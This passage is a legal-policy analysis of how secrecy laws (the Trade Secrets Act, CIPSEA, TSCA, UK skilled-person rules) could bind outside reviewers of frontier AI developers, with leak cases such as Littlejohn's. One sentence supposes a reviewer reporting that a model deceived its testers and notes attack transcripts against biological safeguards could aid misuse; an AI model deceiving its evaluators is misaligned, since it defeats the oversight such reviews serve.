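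An honest mistake about whether a document is confidential is therefore a defense. A Commerce evaluator who knowingly released a protected estimate would meet the standard even if the motive was to warn the public. Garwood acknowledged that, in an extraordinary case, an employee's interest in speaking about a matter of vital public concern might outweigh the government's interest in secrecy. Wallington's was not such a case, so the court didn't need to say when the exception would apply.

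Under the ruling, criminal liability can also depend on the agency's own policy. If Commerce labeled everything it received from developers confidential, its evaluators would risk prosecution for disclosing trivial details. If it had no policy and no other rule forbade release, a prosecutor might be unable to convict anyone.

### What counts as legal authority

A disclosure is a crime only if it is "not authorized by law". The leading case on those words, *Chrysler*, involved a planned official release. Chrysler, a government contractor, had to submit reports on its hiring of women and minorities. In 1975 a Defense Department agency decided to release reports on a Delaware assembly plant to people who had requested them under FOIA. Chrysler sued on the day the release was due.

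The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the government's argument that Labor Department regulations authorized the release. An agency's regulation can authorize a release only if it affects people's rights and obligations, rests on a power that Congress granted, and goes through the required procedure. Congress had shown no interest in publishing business secrets when it passed the laws that Labor relied on. The department had also skipped the public notice and comment that binding rules require. A separate statute that lets department heads manage their own records did not authorize the release either, because Congress had never meant it to loosen section 1905.

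The Court also rejected the government's suggestion that the Act was only an "antileak" law for employees and did not bind the heads of agencies. The secretary of commerce therefore could not make publishing a developer's secrets lawful just by ordering it.

This is a serious obstacle for any reviewer in a covered role who wants to publish her evidence. A letter from her agency promising editorial independence would not be enough if her report contained protected information. She would need a statute that authorizes disclosure, or a properly adopted rule based on a power that Congress meant to cover it. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce write rules on protecting trade secrets, which would be an awkward basis for a rule letting reviewers reveal them.

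### Why the company cannot sue the leaker under the Act

Chrysler also claimed a right to sue under section 1905 itself. The Court rejected this claim because section 1905 is a criminal law and Congress had given no sign that it wanted companies to enforce it. Companies also had another remedy under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions. They could ask a court to review an agency's decision to disclose and argue that the release would violate section 1905.

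A company can sue to stop an agency from releasing its information, but only after the agency has made a final decision to release it. Lawyers call this a reverse-FOIA suit. According to the Justice Department, the company must show why the information should stay secret, and the court normally looks only at the record the agency compiled before the lawsuit. If the requester withdraws the request, the case ends.

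Anthropic could sue to stop Commerce from releasing a risk report that someone had requested. Such a suit would not help against an evaluator who posted the report online without warning, because there would be no agency decision to review and the information would already be public. Under the Trade Secrets Act, the company could only ask the Justice Department to prosecute the evaluator. By contrast, section 7431 of the tax code lets taxpayers sue for damages when their return information is unlawfully disclosed.

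### How the Act turns a FOIA exemption into a ban

*Chrysler* held that FOIA's exemptions, including Exemption 4 for trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, permit an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. The requirement comes from the Trade Secrets Act. The Justice Department's *Significant New Decisions* (1987) reports that the D.C. Circuit found the Act "at least coextensive" with Exemption 4 in *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan*. In *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. Sheila E. Widnall*, a 1995 case about an Air Force contractor, the same court concluded that once a company shows that its material falls within Exemption 4, the Act bars the government from releasing it. The Seventh Circuit has suggested a different interpretation, so whether the Act bars release may depend on where the company sues.

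An early Justice Department paper, *Policy Discussion*, explains that if no exemption covers a record, FOIA requires its release and so provides the legal authority needed under section 1905.

Much therefore depends on how much safety evidence falls within Exemption 4. The Justice Department's *Exemption 4* guide describes two categories, one of which is trade secrets. The D.C. Circuit defines "trade secret" narrowly for FOIA, as something used in making a product. In a case about airbags, the court held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets because they described the finished product. By that logic, a training method might be a trade secret, but a test result showing what a finished model can do probably would not be.

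The test result could still be protected as confidential commercial information, which is a much larger category. The D.C. Circuit treated health and safety reports from a nonprofit nuclear power institute as commercial because their release could affect the fortunes of its member utilities. (The full court later set the decision aside on other grounds.) A report by METR or an IVO could be commercial for the same reason, even if its author had no commercial purpose. But in 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that commercial harm from disclosure is not enough by itself, and that the information must be commercial in nature.

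The Supreme Court made secrecy easier to claim in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Before then, companies generally had to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Now they only have to show that they customarily and actually keep the information private, at least where the government has promised to do the same. Most of what developers redact from their risk reports would easily meet that test.

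Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, Commerce would have to keep secret any part of a FRONTIER Act incident report that fell within Exemption 4, unless Congress or a valid rule authorized its release. Commerce might therefore be unable to publish much of the evidence it received, even if its officials thought the public should see it.

### Four readers of one report

Suppose the FRONTIER Act has become law and four people read the same unredacted risk report. Each posts the report's estimate of training compute online, knowing it is confidential.

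The Act applies to **a federal evaluator** at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, if the developer gave the report to the center. She is a federal employee who received the estimate through her work, and it makes no difference whether the developer had to submit the report or volunteered it. She could face up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, and would lose her job.

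The Act would cover **a professor who advises the center** as a special government employee, for as long as she serves. Federal ethics law defines a special government employee as an officer or employee who serves for no more than 130 days in any 365, with or without pay, and Section 1905 has no exception for part-time or unpaid employees. If she had instead joined an advisory committee as the representative of an outside group, she ordinarily would not be a government employee, and the Act would not cover her.

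A reviewer who disclosed the estimate after her appointment ended might escape the Act, even though she learned it in a covered role. Section 1905 punishes anyone who discloses while "being" an officer or employee. For people on chapter 37 assignments, Congress wrote "is or was assigned", which plainly covers them afterward. A defense lawyer would argue that Congress knew how to cover former employees and did so for only one group. Section 6103 of the tax code and the OCC's rule both bind people after they leave.

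The Act doesn't apply to a nonprofit evaluator under contract to the developer, such as a member of METR's team at Anthropic, because she holds no federal job and received the report directly from the company. The developer could sue her or her employer under the contract.

Prosecutors might try the federal law on trade secret theft, which isn't limited to officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), the thief must be aware that taking the secret will injure its owner and benefit someone else. That would be easier to prove against a reviewer who sells the estimate to a rival than against one who posts it as a warning.

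**A subcontractor of a licensed IVO.** The Act would not cover a biosecurity specialist whom the IVO hired for one chapter of its report, even though her work has a public purpose and the IVO must send the report to Commerce. A license does not turn a private body into a federal agency or its subcontractors into federal employees. Section 1905's mention of reports filed with an agency would not bring her under the Act either, because it only describes how protected information can reach someone the section already covers. The FRONTIER Act would hold her to the IVO's confidentiality obligations, but without a criminal penalty.

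Each leak would harm the developer equally, but only the evaluator and the professor would risk prison under section 1905, and the professor's risk might end with her appointment.

### Closing the gap by appointment

An agency could bring some outside reviewers under the Act without new legislation by appointing them as special government employees. The reviewers could keep their outside jobs. The suitability rules for federal positions would also apply to them, so the government could vet them before they read anything.

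Appointing outside reviewers as government employees would make them more independent of developers in one respect. Section 208 of Title 18, a federal conflict-of-interest law, makes it a crime for a government employee to take part in a government matter that affects her own financial interests or those of her outside employer, unless she has a waiver or an exemption applies. Accenture's staff would probably have trouble taking part in a government review of Anthropic, because Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation.

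But these reviewers would depend on the government instead. The agency would choose them, assign their work, and decide whether to reappoint them and what to do with their findings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has reportedly stopped issuing public reports, and reviewers appointed there could expect the halt to apply to their reports too. The First Amendment would give them limited protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that it does not protect public employees from discipline for statements they make as part of their official duties.

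The 130-day limit is a practical problem too. It suits an expert who reads a few reports a year, but not an embedded evaluator who works at a developer every day. Two kinds of agency assignment last longer:

- Chapter 37 assignments could run for up to two years, but the program was for information technology managers, and Congress allowed no new assignments after its first five years. It also barred participants from seeing nonpublic information of commercial value to their home employer.
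- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. It treats them as federal employees for the purposes of section 1905. A nonprofit must meet the law's definition to take part, and it is not obvious that every AI evaluation group would.

Borrowed staff can stay on their home organization's payroll, which makes it easier for them to return if they fall out with the agency. But they do the agency's work while on assignment.

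An appointment would also change little unless the reviewer read the report as part of her government duties. If Commerce appointed a METR researcher for ten days of advice a year, the Act still wouldn't cover what she learned at Anthropic on METR's behalf.

### Closing it by amendment

Congress could instead add private reviewers to the list, as it added outsiders in 1980, 1992 and 2002. The new clause might cover anyone who works for a licensed IVO or one of its subcontractors. Those reviewers would stay with their employer, and no agency could reassign them or withhold their report because it disliked the conclusions.

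If Congress copied the housing agency's phrase and covered people "acting on behalf of" Commerce, someone could argue that reviewers are the department's agents and should follow its instructions. Naming licensed reviewers directly would avoid that. The clause should also cover people who "are or were" reviewers, so that the duty doesn't end when they change jobs.

A clause limited to IVOs would not cover METR's current team, which works under a private contract and has no license. Congress could cover everyone who reviews safety evidence for a large developer, but then a company could expose a person to prosecution just by hiring her. It would be safer to cover the reviewers listed on a public register, because they would know when they had taken on the duty of confidentiality.

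*Wallington* also poses a problem because the court tied confidentiality to a law, a regulation or an agency's policy, and a private reviewer has no agency to set such a policy. If the amendment treated a developer's own confidentiality label as sufficient, the company under review could decide which disclosures were crimes. Commerce could instead set the protected categories by regulation, after public comment, and developers could claim confidentiality only for information in those categories.

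The amendment would also have to authorize reviewers to publish their conclusions about a named company. Section 1905 is so broad that it might cover a sentence such as "the safeguards failed in most of our tests" as information about the company's "processes" or "operations". Without an explicit exception, a careful reviewer would ask the developer or a government lawyer to approve each sentence before publication, and would lose much of the editorial control that METR negotiated at Anthropic.

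## Which laws already bind outside experts who are not officials?

Congress has made leaking a crime punishable by prison for several groups of private experts, without making them government employees. Besides tax contractors, these groups include researchers who use confidential federal statistics and contractors who review chemical makers' secrets. Rules on nuclear safeguards information also bind private people, but rely more heavily on screening them. British law goes further by making it a crime for consultants to leak what they learn when a financial firm hires and pays them to investigate the firm itself.

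### An oath to the Census Bureau

Outside economists use the Census Bureau's confidential records on people and businesses for research under an arrangement called special sworn status. They keep their university jobs but take on the same secrecy duty as the Bureau's own staff. Section 23(c) of title 13 of the U.S. Code lets the secretary of commerce use temporary staff, including employees of private organizations, to assist the Bureau in its authorized work if they first swear to observe the limits in section 9 of the same title.

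The economist first proposes a project. The statute admits outsiders only as assistants, so the Bureau has to find that the project would benefit its own programs. She then goes through a background check, including fingerprinting, and takes the oath. She doesn't need a security clearance or US citizenship, although the Bureau generally expects foreign nationals to have lived in the country for three of the previous five years.

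She does the work in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a secure room usually at a university or a Federal Reserve Bank. The records stay on the Bureau's computers. She can write and run her own code there, but she can't take results away until Bureau staff have checked that nobody could use them to identify a person or business. The check is about identification, so she can still draw conclusions the Bureau dislikes.

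Section 9 limits a sworn outside expert to statistical uses of the data, forbids her to publish anything that would identify whoever supplied it, and bars people who have not taken the oath from seeing individual records. Under section 214, a leak can be punished by up to five years in prison and, as with tax information, a fine of up to $250,000. The section covers anyone "being or having been" sworn staff, so the duty lasts for life.

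If Congress gave it the power, Commerce could ask AI reviewers to take a similar oath while they kept their jobs at METR or a university. The department would run the background check, and each reviewer would know exactly when her duty of confidentiality, backed by criminal penalties, began. The data centers also suggest that reviewers could do more than take notes in a controlled room, though studying a frontier model might take far more computing power than an economist needs to study payrolls.

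A safety review has to name the developer, so the output check would instead have to test whether a passage revealed a protected technical detail, such as the compute estimate in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report. A government checker would have no commercial reason to cut the passage. But an agency under political pressure might delay an embarrassing report and call the delay a confidentiality check.

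### Agents of the statistical agencies

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) similarly lets federal statistical agencies designate outsiders as "agents" by contract or special agreement. Congress passed it in 2002 and reenacted it in a law signed in January 2019. According to the law's *Definitions* section in the U.S. Code, an agent can be an employee of a private organization or a university researcher, including someone with special sworn status at the Census Bureau. Self-employed consultants can also qualify.

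The agent agrees in writing to obey the agency's confidentiality laws and works under the supervision of its staff, for statistical purposes only. The act requires no background check or nationality test, so whether an agent faces either depends on the agency. The agent may generally publish statistics but not information that identifies a respondent, unless the respondent gives informed consent.

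Under section 3572 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, an agent who willfully leaks information faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The prosecutor must show that she knew the law prohibited disclosing "the specific information", which protects someone who honestly misjudges what a table reveals. The penalty applies only if she had taken an oath or sworn to observe the section's limits.

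Congress specified when this duty ends less carefully than it did for the Census Bureau. Section 3572 punishes someone who discloses while "being" an agent and doesn't mention former agents. A researcher who leaked after her agreement expired could argue, as a former adviser could under the Trade Secrets Act, that the criminal penalty doesn't apply to her, though the written agreement might still bind her.

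CIPSEA protects information collected for statistical purposes, which rules it out for most AI reviews. The act treats regulatory and enforcement uses that affect a particular respondent as nonstatistical, so an agency couldn't designate METR as its agent to judge whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate. The agency might be able to collect incident counts from every developer and have agents analyze them, provided the companies could stay anonymous despite being so few.

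### Contractors who read chemical secrets

The Toxic Substances Control Act has a purpose closer to a safety review. Chemical makers must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about their substances, some of it commercially valuable, and EPA uses private contractors to help assess it. Section 14 of the act (15 U.S.C. § 2613) requires EPA to disclose protected information to a contractor and its employees if the agency's head considers this necessary for their work under the act.

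The contractor doesn't have to sign anything with the chemical maker, and the statute doesn't require EPA to notify the company before sharing its secrets. Under EPA's regulations, as reproduced by J. J. Keller's compliance site, contractors must safeguard the information EPA gives them and can use or disclose it only as their contract permits. Section 14 doesn't require a background check or nationality test, though EPA may set conditions on access and could include either.

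A contractor who knows that information is protected and willfully gives it to someone not entitled to it faces up to a year in prison, a fine, or both. Before 2016, this penalty applied to current and former federal officers and employees, and the law treated contractors as employees. Congress then rewrote the provision to cover any "individual" who obtained the information, or has access to it, under section 14. The new wording doesn't depend on a list of job titles, as the Trade Secrets Act does, which leaves many outsiders uncovered by that Act.

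The duty also lasts as long as the information stays protected, regardless of when the contractor's employment ends. Much of the information is protected for ten years from the date of the company's claim, with further ten-year extensions if the company can justify them. Some categories, such as manufacturing processes and customers' names, stay protected until the company withdraws its claim or EPA learns that the information doesn't qualify. An AI statute could also set different time limits for different kinds of information.

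A chemical company that wants EPA to keep information confidential must state, when submitting it, that the company has taken reasonable steps to protect the information and has a reasonable basis for expecting substantial competitive harm from disclosure. A company official must certify the claim. EPA must then review nearly all claims that would hide a chemical's identity and at least 25% of the other claims that need justification. But the exemptions are generous. Claims about manufacturing processes need no detailed justification, and AI developers would surely ask for the same treatment for training methods.

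Section 14's exception for health and safety studies is the part that would help AI reviewers most. EPA can release such a study if the chemical is already on the market or if the act requires testing or advance notice of it. The exception doesn't allow EPA to reveal how a company makes the chemical or the proportions in a mixture. The criminal penalty covers only protected information, so a contractor who revealed an unprotected study would not commit this crime, though her contract could still forbid it.

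Congress could make a similar distinction for AI between the results of a safety test and the methods used to train the model. METR could then report that a model had deceived its testers or that a safeguard had failed, even if the developer objected. The exception would still need a limit for results that could enable misuse. The transcript of a successful attack on a model's biological safeguards might help someone repeat the attack, whereas a finding that a chemical damages the liver doesn't usually help anyone make the chemical.

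EPA must also release protected information when the head of the agency decides that disclosure is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment, whatever the cost to the company. The contractor cannot make that decision. EPA normally gives the company 15 days' notice, but need not do so if the harm is imminent and substantial.

### Stopped at the gate

None of these rules would help an expert whom the company could lawfully keep out. Stauffer Chemical established that a company could keep such an expert out under the Clean Air Act, which gave a right of entry to EPA's head "or his authorized representative" but didn't define "authorized representative".

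On April 10, 1980, four inspectors arrived unannounced at Stauffer's phosphate plant near Sage, Wyoming. One was an EPA engineer, one worked for the state, and two worked for GCA Corporation, a North Carolina company under contract to EPA. The GCA employees were to carry out the inspection under the engineer's supervision. Stauffer offered to admit the officials but said the GCA employees would first have to sign a nondisclosure and hold-harmless agreement. The team refused and left, according to *Stauffer Chemical Co. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (McWilliams, 1981).

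Stauffer also wanted to limit inspectors to emission sources and to withhold any information it considered inappropriate "in its sole judgment". EPA obtained a warrant naming GCA's employees and returned on May 13. Stauffer turned the team away again and went to court the same afternoon. A federal judge eventually barred EPA from using contractors at any Stauffer plant in Wyoming without the company's permission.

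The trial judge found that many of the plant's processes were highly proprietary, and that an inspector could discover some of them just by looking at the equipment. But Stauffer didn't object to contractors as such. According to the trial court's findings in Environmental Law Reporter (1981), its lawyer had told EPA that the two sides had already reached acceptable agreements for contractors to visit other Stauffer plants, and that the company wanted to protect its information and avoid lawsuits.

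Stauffer fought because of the secrets, but the Tenth Circuit decided the appeal on who could be an authorized representative. McWilliams, writing for the court, held that only EPA's own personnel could. He relied on a 1970 congressional report on the Clean Air Act that referred to inspections by government personnel, and on a 1972 Senate report that said representatives under the Clean Water Act, which had nearly identical wording, must be full-time EPA employees. McWilliams admitted that the matter was not "open-and-shut" and that parts of the Clean Air Act were hard to reconcile.

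Other judges read the same words differently, and the split ran through two more appeals courts:

| Court | Date | May EPA use private inspectors? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit (Wyoming plant) | May 1981 | No | Congressional reports pointed to EPA personnel |
| Ninth Circuit (Bunker Hill, Idaho) | October 1981 | Yes | Plain meaning of "authorized representative", and deference to EPA |
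| Sixth Circuit (Stauffer's Tennessee plant) | July 1982 | No | Contractors' employees are not representatives; EPA had also lost the same issue to Stauffer in Wyoming |
| Supreme Court (same Tennessee plant) | January 1984 | Not decided | EPA could not litigate the issue against Stauffer again |

The Ninth Circuit saw no need to look beyond the statute's text. It reasoned that because EPA had hired the inspectors to represent it, they were its representatives (Environmental Law Reporter, *In re Clean Air Act Admin. Inspection of the Bunker Hill Co*, 1981). In the Tennessee case, Wiseman ruled for EPA at trial (*United States v. Stauffer Chemical Co*, 1981), but the Sixth Circuit reversed him (Environmental Law Reporter, *United States v. Stauffer Chem. Co*, 1982).

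EPA then asked the Supreme Court to settle the question, but the Court did not. Rehnquist (1984), in *United States v. Stauffer Chemical Co.*, held for the Court that the government could not relitigate an issue it had already lost to the same company on nearly identical facts. The ruling left Stauffer's win in place, and other companies' obligations still depended on which circuit they were in.

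Congress had already avoided this problem in the federal hazardous waste law. The law originally gave inspection powers only to officers and employees, and in 1980 Congress added "representatives" to let contractors inspect too, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1982). EPA has remained cautious about using contractors where the text is less clear. In a memo on inspections of federal facilities, EPA (2013) told its staff that contractors should do Clean Air Act evaluations only in rare circumstances and with written approval. It advised against using contractors under the federal pesticide law, which reserves inspections for government officers and employees.

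The FRONTIER Act would avoid the basic dispute because it expressly gives IVOs access to records and staff. A developer could still try Stauffer's argument against a biosecurity laboratory hired by an IVO, unless the final text gives subcontractors a right of access as well as the IVO's obligations. A personal, statutory confidentiality duty would also weaken the developer's case for making each reviewer sign the developer's own agreement before entry, but would not eliminate it, since a company may want its own right to sue.

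### The UK's skilled persons

The UK solved both problems for financial firms in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. Under section 166, a regulator can require a firm to commission a report from an outside expert, called a skilled person, or can appoint the expert itself. The firm and its service providers must give the expert all the help she reasonably requires, and the regulator can get a court order if they refuse.

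The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two main regulators, decides what the review will cover. If the firm chooses the expert, the FCA must approve the choice. According to the FCA's *SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons*, it considers whether she has the necessary skills, whether she would be judging her own earlier work, and whether she is detached enough from the firm to be objective. Accountants, lawyers and people with technical skills can qualify. Neither section 166 nor the FCA's guidance requires a criminal background check or excludes foreign nationals.

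The firm signs the contract with the expert, but the FCA sets some of its most important terms. The firm must waive any duty of confidentiality that would stop the expert from giving the FCA the information it needs. The FCA can ask for her working papers and any draft she showed the firm, which makes it harder for the firm to soften the findings without the FCA noticing. The FCA can enforce these terms itself, and the firm can't change them without the FCA's consent.

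Section 348 of the act makes the expert a "primary recipient" of confidential information. This is information about anyone's business or affairs that she received for the purposes of the regulator's work. She may not disclose it without the consent of the person who supplied it and, if different, of the person it concerns, unless Treasury regulations permit the disclosure. The duty applies even if the firm gives her the information directly and the regulator never sees it. The duty also binds anyone who gets the information from her, directly or indirectly, so it covers a colleague or subcontractor without a separate agreement.

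A breach is a crime under section 352, punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine or both. The accused has a defense if she proves that she had no reason to suspect the information was confidential and that she took all reasonable precautions. This rule is harsher than CIPSEA and the Toxic Substances Control Act, which make the prosecutor prove that the leaker knew the disclosure was prohibited.

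The duty under section 348 has no expiry date, but it stops applying to information that has lawfully been made public. A leak doesn't end the duty, so a skilled person can't confirm a story just because it has leaked. She may use summaries from which nobody could learn anything about a particular person or company, but otherwise she can't publish her findings about the firm on her own authority. Her report usually goes to the regulator through the firm, which gets a chance to comment first.

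The FCA used this power to require 31 reviews in 2025/26, according to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. The firm under review appointed the expert in 26 of them, and the FCA appointed the expert in the other five. Nineteen reviews finished during the year, at an average cost of £2.5 million, which the firms paid.

### When the developer pays the reviewer

The table compares the four laws on the points that matter most to someone deciding whether an outside expert may read a company's secrets.

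| Law | Maximum prison term | Background check | Control on publication | Foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census special sworn status | Five years | Required by the Bureau | Bureau checks that results identify nobody | Can qualify, generally after three years' residence |
| CIPSEA | Five years | Left to the agency | No identifiable information without consent | No bar in the statute |
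| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 14 | One year | None in the statute; EPA may set conditions | Only what the contract permits; safety studies are largely unprotected | No bar in the statute |
| Financial Services and Markets Act | Two years | None in the statute; regulator checks skills and conflicts | Consent or a legal exception needed | No bar in the statute |

A law can bind a reviewer to secrecy even if the developer pays the reviewer. A university pays the Census researcher and a bank may pay the skilled person, yet criminal law binds both to secrecy. The three American laws, however, assume that the outsider works for a government agency or under an agreement with one, and a reviewer hired by an AI developer would lack that connection.

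Suppose Anthropic gives the 2025 compute estimate directly to a reviewer it has hired, and she posts it online. A law copied word for word from section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act would not apply to her, because it punishes people who got the information under that section, and she got it from the company. The British wording would cover her if a regulator had required the review and approved her appointment. It would not cover METR's current work at Anthropic, because no regulator ordered it.

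IVOs under the FRONTIER Act would be closer to skilled persons. The developer would hire the IVO, but Commerce would license it and receive its report. Congress could therefore borrow the British rule that protects information even when it comes directly from the company. Congress should probably keep the requirement in CIPSEA and the Toxic Substances Control Act that a leaker knew the disclosure was prohibited. An oath like the Census Bureau's would make that knowledge easier to prove. Commerce could also require a background check before the oath, without requiring reviewers to be citizens.

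The British contract terms would carry over well too. If Commerce could demand an IVO's drafts and working papers, a developer would find it harder to use its comments to bury a finding. But even if a regulator approves every appointment, a reviewer earning a £2.5 million fee still has an incentive to please the client. Only 11 consulting firms carried out all 31 of the FCA's reviews in 2025/26, and a consultant may hope for other work from the same clients. The FCA can appoint the expert itself instead of letting the firm under review choose, and its guidance gives sensitive matters as an example of when it might. Commerce would need a similar power for cases where a developer chooses a reviewer that is already its business partner, as Accenture is Anthropic's.

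None of these laws guarantees a paid AI reviewer the right to publish conclusions about a named company. The exception for health and safety studies is the best starting point, but EPA's version leaves a contractor bound by her contract, so a version for AI would have to give the right to publish to the reviewer herself.

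## How often are these duties broken, and what happens then?

US prosecutors rarely use the laws that make leaking punishable by prison. TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University that compiles federal enforcement records, listed two prosecutions under the Trade Secrets Act for fiscal year 2026, which had not yet ended. The Act covers about two million civilian employees.

TRAC's page on the Act doesn't define "prosecution." In bulletins such as *Prosecutions for January 2026*, which covers IRS referrals, TRAC counts defendants and ranks them by lead charge. If it counts Trade Secrets Act cases the same way, the figure leaves out anyone charged mainly with another crime, such as wire fraud. It would also leave out employees whose agencies fired them without involving a prosecutor.

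### Snooping and leaking at the IRS

The tax system has fuller figures because it has its own watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). TIGTA investigated 1,028 cases of suspected unauthorized access or disclosure between October 2017 and July 2023, according to its report *Access to and Safeguarding Federal Tax Information* (2024). About 92,000 people had access to sensitive IRS systems at the end of that period, so there were roughly two investigations a year for every thousand people with access.

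Almost none of the cases reached a court. Prosecutors declined 642 of them, and TIGTA never referred another 380, in some instances because the allegation was false or the employee had opened the file by accident. Only six had led to a prosecution or were still awaiting a decision. Prosecutors commonly consider how many records the employee opened, why, and whether she passed anything on. Someone who looks up a neighbor once and tells nobody is unlikely to be prosecuted, even if the statute allows it.

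An employer is more likely to act on a breach than a prosecutor is. NSTP's *IRS Security of Taxpayer Information* cites figures from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In fiscal years 2012 to 2021, the IRS completed 1,694 investigations of employees for willful unauthorized access to taxpayer data and substantiated 27% of them. Discipline included suspension. Over the same decade, the Justice Department accepted 35 access and disclosure cases and won 24 guilty verdicts, FedScoop reports. The IRS confirmed 24% of 204 disclosure cases, or about 49.

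GAO left contractors out of these counts, and a contractor committed the largest known leak in IRS history. According to Accounting Today's *TIGTA*, TIGTA's disclosure cases fell from 126 in 2018 to 58 in 2019, and there were 46 in 2023, though the 2023 count stops in July. These figures count cases under investigation, so they include allegations that turned out to be wrong.

Investigators can count only the leaks that somebody notices. Snooping at the IRS is unusually easy to detect because computers record who opens a file, but no log would record an AI reviewer describing a training method to a friend over dinner. Prosecutions may be rare because people rarely leak or because prosecutors have other priorities. The 642 declined cases suggest that prosecutors' priorities are part of the reason, at least for snooping.

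No published study appears to compare how often people with and without security clearances leak secrets. Such a study would be hard to do well, because cleared staff handle different secrets and are monitored differently, and foreign governments have good reason to hide that they have obtained a secret. The figures therefore cannot show how many leaks a clearance would prevent among AI reviewers.

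### Charles Littlejohn

Charles Littlejohn, who worked for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, became a consultant to the IRS in 2017 so that he could steal President Trump's tax returns. According to the Justice Department's *Former IRS Contractor Sentenced for Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations*, he ran broad database searches to hide whose records he wanted, then uploaded the records to a private website to get around controls on large transfers. He later saved copies on several devices, including an iPod.

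In 2019 he gave Trump's records to *The New York Times*, which began publishing stories about them in September 2020. In the summer of 2020 he also took the records of about 7,600 wealthy people and 600 entities. He gave those to ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, which used them in about 50 articles.

Prosecutors charged Charles Littlejohn in September 2023 with one count of unauthorized disclosure under section 7213 of the tax code, and he pleaded guilty the next month. The trial judge said she was "perplexed" that prosecutors had not brought more charges. The sentencing guidelines range was 12 to 18 months, but in January 2024 she gave him the five-year maximum and a $5,000 fine. The D.C. Circuit upheld the sentence in July 2026, in *United States of America v. Charles Edward Littlejohn* (Walker, 2026). To argue that the sentence was too harsh, his lawyers had cited 27 cases they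 said were similar. Only nine involved section 7213, and the oldest of those dated from 1991.

Littlejohn had received regular training on the criminal penalties, and he told the court he had expected to end up in a courtroom, according to CBS News' *Feds yank contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton after Trump tax leak*. He thought the public needed the information, so the threat of prison did not deter him. An outside reviewer convinced that an AI developer was hiding a grave danger might reason the same way.

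The penalty did not deter him, but better controls might have stopped him. The IRS has since told TIGTA that it improved its audit logs, disabled external storage devices and restricted emails containing taxpayer data. But TIGTA found failures in basic controls. In July 2023, 279 people who had left the IRS still had access to sensitive systems. So did 19 contractors whose latest background determinations were unfavorable, though 11 of them later received favorable ones.

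The harm continued after the prosecution ended. Treasury puts the number of people affected at about 406,000, presumably including many whose details appeared in someone else's records. TIGTA's *Thousands of Notifications to Taxpayers Affected by the Large-Scale Data Breach* (2025) reports that thousands of the warning letters came back undeliverable. ProPublica still holds records it has not published, and the D.C. Circuit treated the victims' continuing fear of exposure as a good reason for the long sentence.

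### Who pays for a contractor's leak?

Under section 7431, the United States is liable for its employees' leaks but not for a contractor's. Littlejohn probably did not have enough money to compensate thousands of wealthy victims, so several of them argued that the government or Booz Allen should pay.

Ken Griffin, who runs the hedge fund Citadel, sued the IRS in December 2022. He argued, among other theories, that Littlejohn was legally an employee of the United States, according to *Griffin v. Internal Revenue Service*. The government called Littlejohn a contractor employed by a consulting firm. In April 2024 the court dismissed Griffin's separate Privacy Act claim but let the employment argument continue. Two months later the IRS apologized to Griffin and the other victims, and he dropped the suit. The IRS (2024) admitted in its apology that it had failed to prevent the leak but still called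 Littlejohn a contractor.

Trump, two of his sons and the Trump Organization sued the IRS in January 2026 for at least $10 billion. They claimed that every view of an article containing the leaked data was a separate violation worth $1,000, according to Thomson Reuters' *Trump Ends $10B Legal Battle With IRS as DOJ Orders Settlement Fund*. A group that included a former IRS commissioner told the court that the claim came too late and named the wrong defendant, because Littlejohn was not a federal employee. Trump withdrew the suit in May, before the court ruled. In July a federal judge called it a "bad faith" attempt to manipulate the judicial process, according to Tillman's *Judge rules Trump IRS immunity deal has no 'basis in law'* (2026).

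A proposed class action in Maryland may produce an answer. Bloomberg Tax's *Booz Allen, IRS Can't Escape Class Suit Over Littlejohn Leaks* (2026) reports that the government claimed immunity, but Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby refused on April 2, 2026, to dismiss the claims against either the IRS or Booz Allen. The Tax Adviser's *Court allows Sec. 7431 tax information disclosure claim to go forward* describes another suit, in which a court let a victim pursue Booz Allen on the theory that an employer is liable for its employee's violation. Neither ruling decided whether anyone must pay.

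In January 2026 Treasury canceled its contracts with Booz Allen, worth $21 million, and the firm's shares fell by about 10%. Treasury blamed the firm for inadequate safeguards. Booz Allen replied that the crimes took place on government systems, which it could not monitor (Cohen 2026, *Treasury cancels $21 million in Booz Allen contracts*).

METR could face the same problem at Anthropic, where its researchers use the company's hardware and internal systems. If one of them copied files, Anthropic might have the logs while METR faced the lawsuit. An AI law that let developers sue over leaks should specify who is responsible for monitoring each system, and whether a reviewer's employer must pay for a leak it could not have seen happening. Otherwise courts could still be deciding who is liable years after a leak, as they are with Littlejohn's.

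### Three leaks from financial regulators

Rohit Bansal left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for Goldman Sachs in 2014. Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the Reserve Bank, passed him confidential supervisory information, including material about a bank that Goldman was advising. Goldman discovered the leak that autumn and fired Bansal. In November 2015 both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanor theft of government property, and they later received probation.

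Prosecutors had few secrecy laws to choose from. Reserve Bank staff are not federal civil servants, so it was doubtful that the Trade Secrets Act covered them, and section 1906 protects only borrowers' names and loan collateral. Regulators could more easily punish Goldman, which paid $50 million to New York's Department of Financial Services in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016.

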